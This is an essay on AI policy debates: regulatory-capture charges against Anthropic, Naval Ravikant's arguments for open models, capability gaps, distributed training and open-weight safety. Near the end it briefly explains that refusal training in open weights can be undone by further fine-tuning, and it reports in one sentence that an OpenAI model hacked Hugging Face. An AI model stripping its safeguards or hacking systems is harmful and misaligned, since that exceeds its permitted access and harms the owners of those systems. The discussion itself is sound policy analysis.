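David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has pressed the charge hardest, mostly against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in August on an episode of All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, in which the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his claim that Amodei was pursuing regulatory capture by using fear of AI to persuade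 the government. Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts. The remark reached the public at third hand, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei thinks. Even if he said it, predicting that Anthropic might dominate doesn't show that he plans to achieve this through regulation.

Amodei had answered Sacks at more length in October 2025. He said that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, which were among its most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller developers. The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could easily want more startups that pay to build products on Claude and fewer that train rival models. The exemption is better evidence, because anyone can check it in the law.

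In October 2026, Politico published a leaked AI safety bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already under consideration there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

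A regulator that must go to court to stop a release would do little to keep newcomers out, so the bill does not fit the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals with rules. But it fits Stigler's broader theory well, because an industry can also benefit from a weak regulator that displaces stricter ones. The bill's text does not show whether Anthropic wanted that or was writing the strongest bill it thought Congress would pass.

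Around 22 August, Ravikant posted about the laboratories again, this time about fear as a justification for closed development. This complaint differs from capture, since a company can keep its own model closed without any help from the law. The two overlap only if the company also wants the government to restrict other people's open models. *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". OpenAI signed July's open letter in favour of such models, though somewhat late. Fear can also be both useful to a company and justified, as Ravikant's own fear of biological weapons may be.

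Some critics may not be considering effects on competition at all. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that opponents said a bill would kill open source even though, as he describes it, the bill put expensive requirements on closed laboratories and none on open models. If his description is fair, the bill would have put the leading laboratories at a disadvantage by raising their costs but not those of their open rivals.

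### Why self-interest does not settle it

Even a proven motive would not show that a proposal is bad. The securities rules that Ravikant sought in 2012 suited AngelList, but that did not make his arguments for them any better or worse. The same goes for Hassabis. If testing whether models can help people misuse pathogens would save lives, it would do so even if Google profited.

Motive matters more when the public cannot check a claim. If a laboratory calls its unreleased model dangerous, outsiders cannot examine the model, and the laboratory may gain from being believed. This is a good reason to have independent people examine the model, roughly as Hassabis proposes, and not to let the laboratories write the tests.

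Sincere disagreement also explains much of what the two sides do. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasts Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, with Amodei and others, who fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Each fear also suits the business interests of those who hold it. The newsletter Platformer observes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals "map neatly" onto Meta's commercial interests. For example, he wants legal protection for distillation, which would let Meta train its models on the outputs of the frontier laboratories' models.

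Ravikant also has a financial interest, as he chairs the investment committee of USVC, a fund that holds OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If regulation does protect the leading laboratories, it should make those holdings more valuable, and he is arguing against his own financial interest. At least one other investor has done the same. Joe Lonsdale, a backer of Anthropic, warns in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) that the safety rules the company favours could create an oligopoly.

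But regulation could also lower the value of the fund. A 30-day review would do OpenAI little harm, but an order to withdraw its best model could do a great deal. Ravikant also gains if startups can enter the market cheaply, because AngelList earns money when people found and finance new companies. A light rule that only the largest laboratories can easily satisfy might help USVC and hurt AngelList, while a strict rule might hurt both.

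## The case for open models and his doubts about it

Ravikant has a reason to fear the leading laboratories that is separate from their calls for regulation. He gave it in February 2025 on the All-In episode *JD Vance’s AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, while discussing a speech in which Vice President Vance had criticised Europe for over-regulating technology. Ravikant agreed with Vance and said that AI itself did not scare him, but that he was scared of what "a very small number of people who control AI" would do to everyone else, supposedly for their own good.

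### Control by a few companies

He found it odd that the laboratories said AI was too dangerous for open source but apparently did not think it too dangerous for a private company to own. If they were building something like nuclear weapons, he said, nobody would want one company to own it. He thought OpenAI had the answer when it was a nonprofit working for humanity, and he did not see why it needed to privatise the whole organisation to reward its staff and raise money.

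The nuclear comparison points to a real tension, but it does not support open source. The American government took control of the bomb and kept the designs secret. Someone who believes AI is that dangerous has a reason to nationalise the laboratories but none to publish their models. Ravikant's argument therefore depends on AI being much less dangerous than a nuclear bomb. He believed that in 2025, when he compared fear of AI to a religion, but his remarks on biological weapons a year later make that belief harder to defend.

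Ravikant also argued from fairness on All-In, when the hosts were discussing a court ruling against a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to build an AI search engine. He said it was "a bit rich" for developers to gather the open web, offer a substitute for it, and then close their models for safety reasons. In his view, "if you trained on the open web, your model should be open source." Many people will share the sentiment, but releasing a chatbot's weights doesn't bring back the readers a newspaper has lost to it, and the newspaper may lose more once anyone can run the chatbot for free.

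Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, made a more systematic case against concentration in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands will probably fail, because the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. The attempt would also make society fragile, since a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defenses at the points of attack. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a spam filter has more of that context. Unlike Ravikant's worry about how the people in control will behave, their argument applies even if those people are kind and competent.

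### What "open" would have to mean

On All-In, Ravikant said the best way for America to win was to be "as open, as distributed, as innovative as possible". This combines three things that can exist separately: downloadable weights, competition among many developers, and training spread over many computers. Meta trained its Llama models in its own data centres and then let people download them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard while keeping their best models closed. A group could also train a model on computers all over the world and keep the weights private.

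Downloadable weights protect people from losing a model they already use. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no copies of their own. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept it, but would still depend on its developer for a better one. Competition reduces that dependence, because a customer who dislikes one company's rules can try another company. Spreading training among many owners would reduce it further, since no company would control the supply of new models.

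Most open models also fall short of the strict definition of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe needed to rebuild the model.

Ravikant argued that open technology would leak to China and India, but that America would still win because of network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. David Sacks agreed, pointing out that American companies dominate the internet even though its technology is open. A few minutes later, Ravikant said that few people in the late 1990s had expected Amazon to end up with basically all of e-commerce. The history of the internet therefore supports his claim that a country can share a technology and still profit from it, but it counts against the hope that openness will stop a few companies from taking control.

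### Why the best open models are Chinese

Ganguly's *American AI companies talk about sharing wealth* quotes an X post in which Ravikant complained that the American companies all talk about sharing the wealth, "but all the top open source models are Chinese." On Naval Podcast in June 2026, he said that Grok's published models were a model or two behind, that Google's local models were not really competitive, and that he knew of none from Anthropic. Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had since returned to open weights.

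Ravikant attributes China's openness to self-interest rather than generosity. In the May episode of Naval Podcast, he said that open source "commoditizes their complement". Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other or pay more for it. China makes most of the world's consumer electronics, and its manufacturers have often written bad software for them. Suppose a family will pay $60 for a lamp with a good app, and the app costs the manufacturer $20 per lamp, leaving $40 for the lamp itself. If a free model can write the app for almost nothing, the manufacturer can keep nearly all of the $60 or cut the price and sell more lamps.

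He said that the big cloud companies have the same incentive, and so does Nvidia, because it sells more chips when people use more models. He gave other reasons for China's openness: its labs are behind, they distil American models, they pool their resources, and the government may be encouraging them.

The theory fits the American supporters of open models fairly well. In July, Microsoft organised a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Willison says 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, an enthusiastic defence of the letter, says every signatory either makes open-weight models or sells something complementary to them. The theory fits OpenAI, which signed later, less well because it was still selling closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models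 to stay available*, asked whether such support was genuine. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate.

Ravikant's theory applies to him too. He told the All-In hosts that his next product would combine hardware and software and could not exist without AI, so cheaper models should help his company.

If the theory is right, the supply of open models is not very secure. A Chinese laboratory that catches up may prefer to charge for its best work, and a government that encouraged openness can reverse its policy. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Washington was meanwhile preparing to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American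 exports to them. A listing alone would not forbid Americans to run models already on their computers.

Washington also debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Anthropic did not sign the July letter but issued a separate statement, which Willison quotes. In it, Dario Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's and asked for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Such a crackdown would not affect existing open models, but it could slow the Chinese laboratories that produce the best open models.

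### "You always want more intelligence"

Ravikant admires open models but seems to have little use for them. When Guillermo Rauch asked on Naval Podcast whether anyone there used Chinese models, Ravikant answered "No." At dinner the night before, another guest had argued to him that people would use DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, for 97% of their work and run it repeatedly when they needed more intelligence. Ravikant replied that people would use the most intelligent model, since even an expensive one costs less than a person. He admitted that this "isn't great news", because it would lead to a monopoly or oligopoly.

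His best argument is that users often can't tell when a model has made a mistake. Suppose a cheap model gets a problem right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it will get at least one right answer about 99% of the time. A user who wants a piece of code and has a good test for it can run the test and keep the version that works. But someone deciding whether to buy a company has no such test for choosing between conflicting answers. Taking the most common answer helps when the mistakes are scattered, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time.

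The dinner guest was therefore right about work that is easy to check, which includes a lot of programming. Ravikant uses a version of the method himself. He said he gives the same problem to Codex, Claude and Gemini over and over, and wastes tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) to save time. These are expensive models from three companies, which suggests an oligopoly more than a monopoly.

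The others in the conversation partly supported him. Rauch's company runs a gateway that passes requests from many applications to different AI models. He said the gateway's data showed some use of open models, "but the top is heavily dominated by frontier intelligence." He would choose one of Google's cheaper models for customer support or controlling a web browser, and would consider Chinese ones. Max Hodak uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, including a version of DeepSeek he adapted himself, for personal projects but not for his company's work.

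OpenRouter, which offers developers a similar gateway, found much more use of open models. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the venture capital firm a16z, reported that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and that role-play made up more than half of that traffic. Neither gateway is a fair sample, because developers who sign up for one are presumably more interested than most in comparing models, and models running on people's own computers send no traffic through either.

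The capability gap is also small enough for price to matter. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also used data from the evaluator METR on the longest tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Open models were about 4.4 months behind on this measure. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models, since the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months.

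The figure for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends probably won't continue, partly because distillation requires a better model to copy, so a laboratory that relies on it will find it hard to take the lead.

A steady four-month lag would affect some kinds of work more than others. Someone who wants software for a lamp needs only a good enough model, so once open models reach that level, the leader's further progress hardly matters. Even the smartest model in a distant data centre is no substitute for the tools in Mozilla's examples, which include a phone in East Africa that can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a signal and a Māori broadcaster's speech models for a language with almost no commercial market.

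Ravikant's August remarks are more persuasive because they concern work in which people need a better model than their competitors have. As the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reported in *纳瓦尔回应开源威胁论* (2026), he said that open models would not threaten the frontier laboratories' profits, because the most valuable parts of the economy are competitive. He listed investing, product development, war, cybersecurity and scientific discovery. An investor gains little from a brilliant model if the people trading against them have a better one, so customers in these fields may keep paying for a small lead. Open models could then do most of the world's AI work while closed laboratories made most of the money.

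This prediction is more plausible than the claim that everyone will always want the smartest model. But it weakens his hope that openness can limit the power of a few companies. If having the best model determines who wins wars and makes discoveries, giving everyone the second-best model leaves much of that power with those companies.

### Training on scattered computers

In 2025 Ravikant identified the underlying problem as training, which favours whoever can put the most chips in one place. In May 2026 he wondered on the Naval Podcast whether people could train AI in a distributed way. He called this "an interesting contrarian bet" but added, "I don't yet see the evidence."

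The difficulty is communication, because the links between the computers are far slower than those inside a data centre. In the simplest method, each computer works on different data and shares its proposed changes to the model with the others after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending 200 gigabytes per step, which would take about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Over 100,000 steps, sending the data alone would take five years.

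In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a partial solution called DiLoCo, in which each group of computers takes hundreds of training steps on its own before sharing its changes. In small models, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with little loss of quality. The same reduction would shrink the five years in the example to about four days. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents.

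Distributed training is therefore possible, but Ravikant is right to doubt that it can compete. Those computers were powerful machines in data centres, not home laptops, and the model was far behind the leading ones. Better communication between computers also does not provide the chips needed for training. A large laboratory could use the same technique to connect its own data centres and increase its lead.

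### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer who discovers misuse of an open model cannot recall the downloaded copies or block the people using them, a drawback that Ravikant hardly addresses in his remarks on openness. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection, because developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing what it knows. Someone who has the weights can train it a little more, on examples of answering such requests, until it stops refusing.

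The July letter replied that closed models are not inherently safe either. It says, in a passage Willison quotes, that they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and can be breached or misused. An incident that month, mentioned by Artzi, supported the point: an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Outsiders can also study an open model without its developer's permission because they have the weights. But the reply does not show that open and closed models are equally safe. If thieves steal a closed model's weights, the public is in roughly the same position as if the company had released them.

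Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model, whatever the government decides, as long as it is "open". This is a strong argument against a blanket exemption, because a dangerous developer could avoid every restriction by releasing the weights. An earlier instalment of his newsletter, *AI #176 Part 2*, has a section headed "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". That goes too far if it covers all open models, because the difficult cases are the few near the frontier, and a model that can only diagnose cassava leaves is harmless.

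A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, for example by removing cyberattack material from its training data. Suppose a model would score 90% on a hacking test without this filter and 80% with it, and its predecessor scored 30%. The filter would then have removed only a sixth of the 60-point increase.

Such a modest result would not be surprising in cybersecurity, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming could probably do much of hacking without being trained on it. Filtering may work better in biology, where more of the danger comes from specialised knowledge. A determined user could still try to restore the missing material, but finding it and training the model on it is harder than removing the model's refusals.

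Narayanan and Kapoor would argue for strengthening the targets, and the lead that closed models have over open ones could help. If the best closed models can find software flaws four months before open models can, companies have four months to fix them. This requires the closed laboratories to stay ahead and give defenders early access, so it depends partly on the concentration Ravikant fears. A lead like this would also help much less against a new pathogen, because defences take far longer to prepare.
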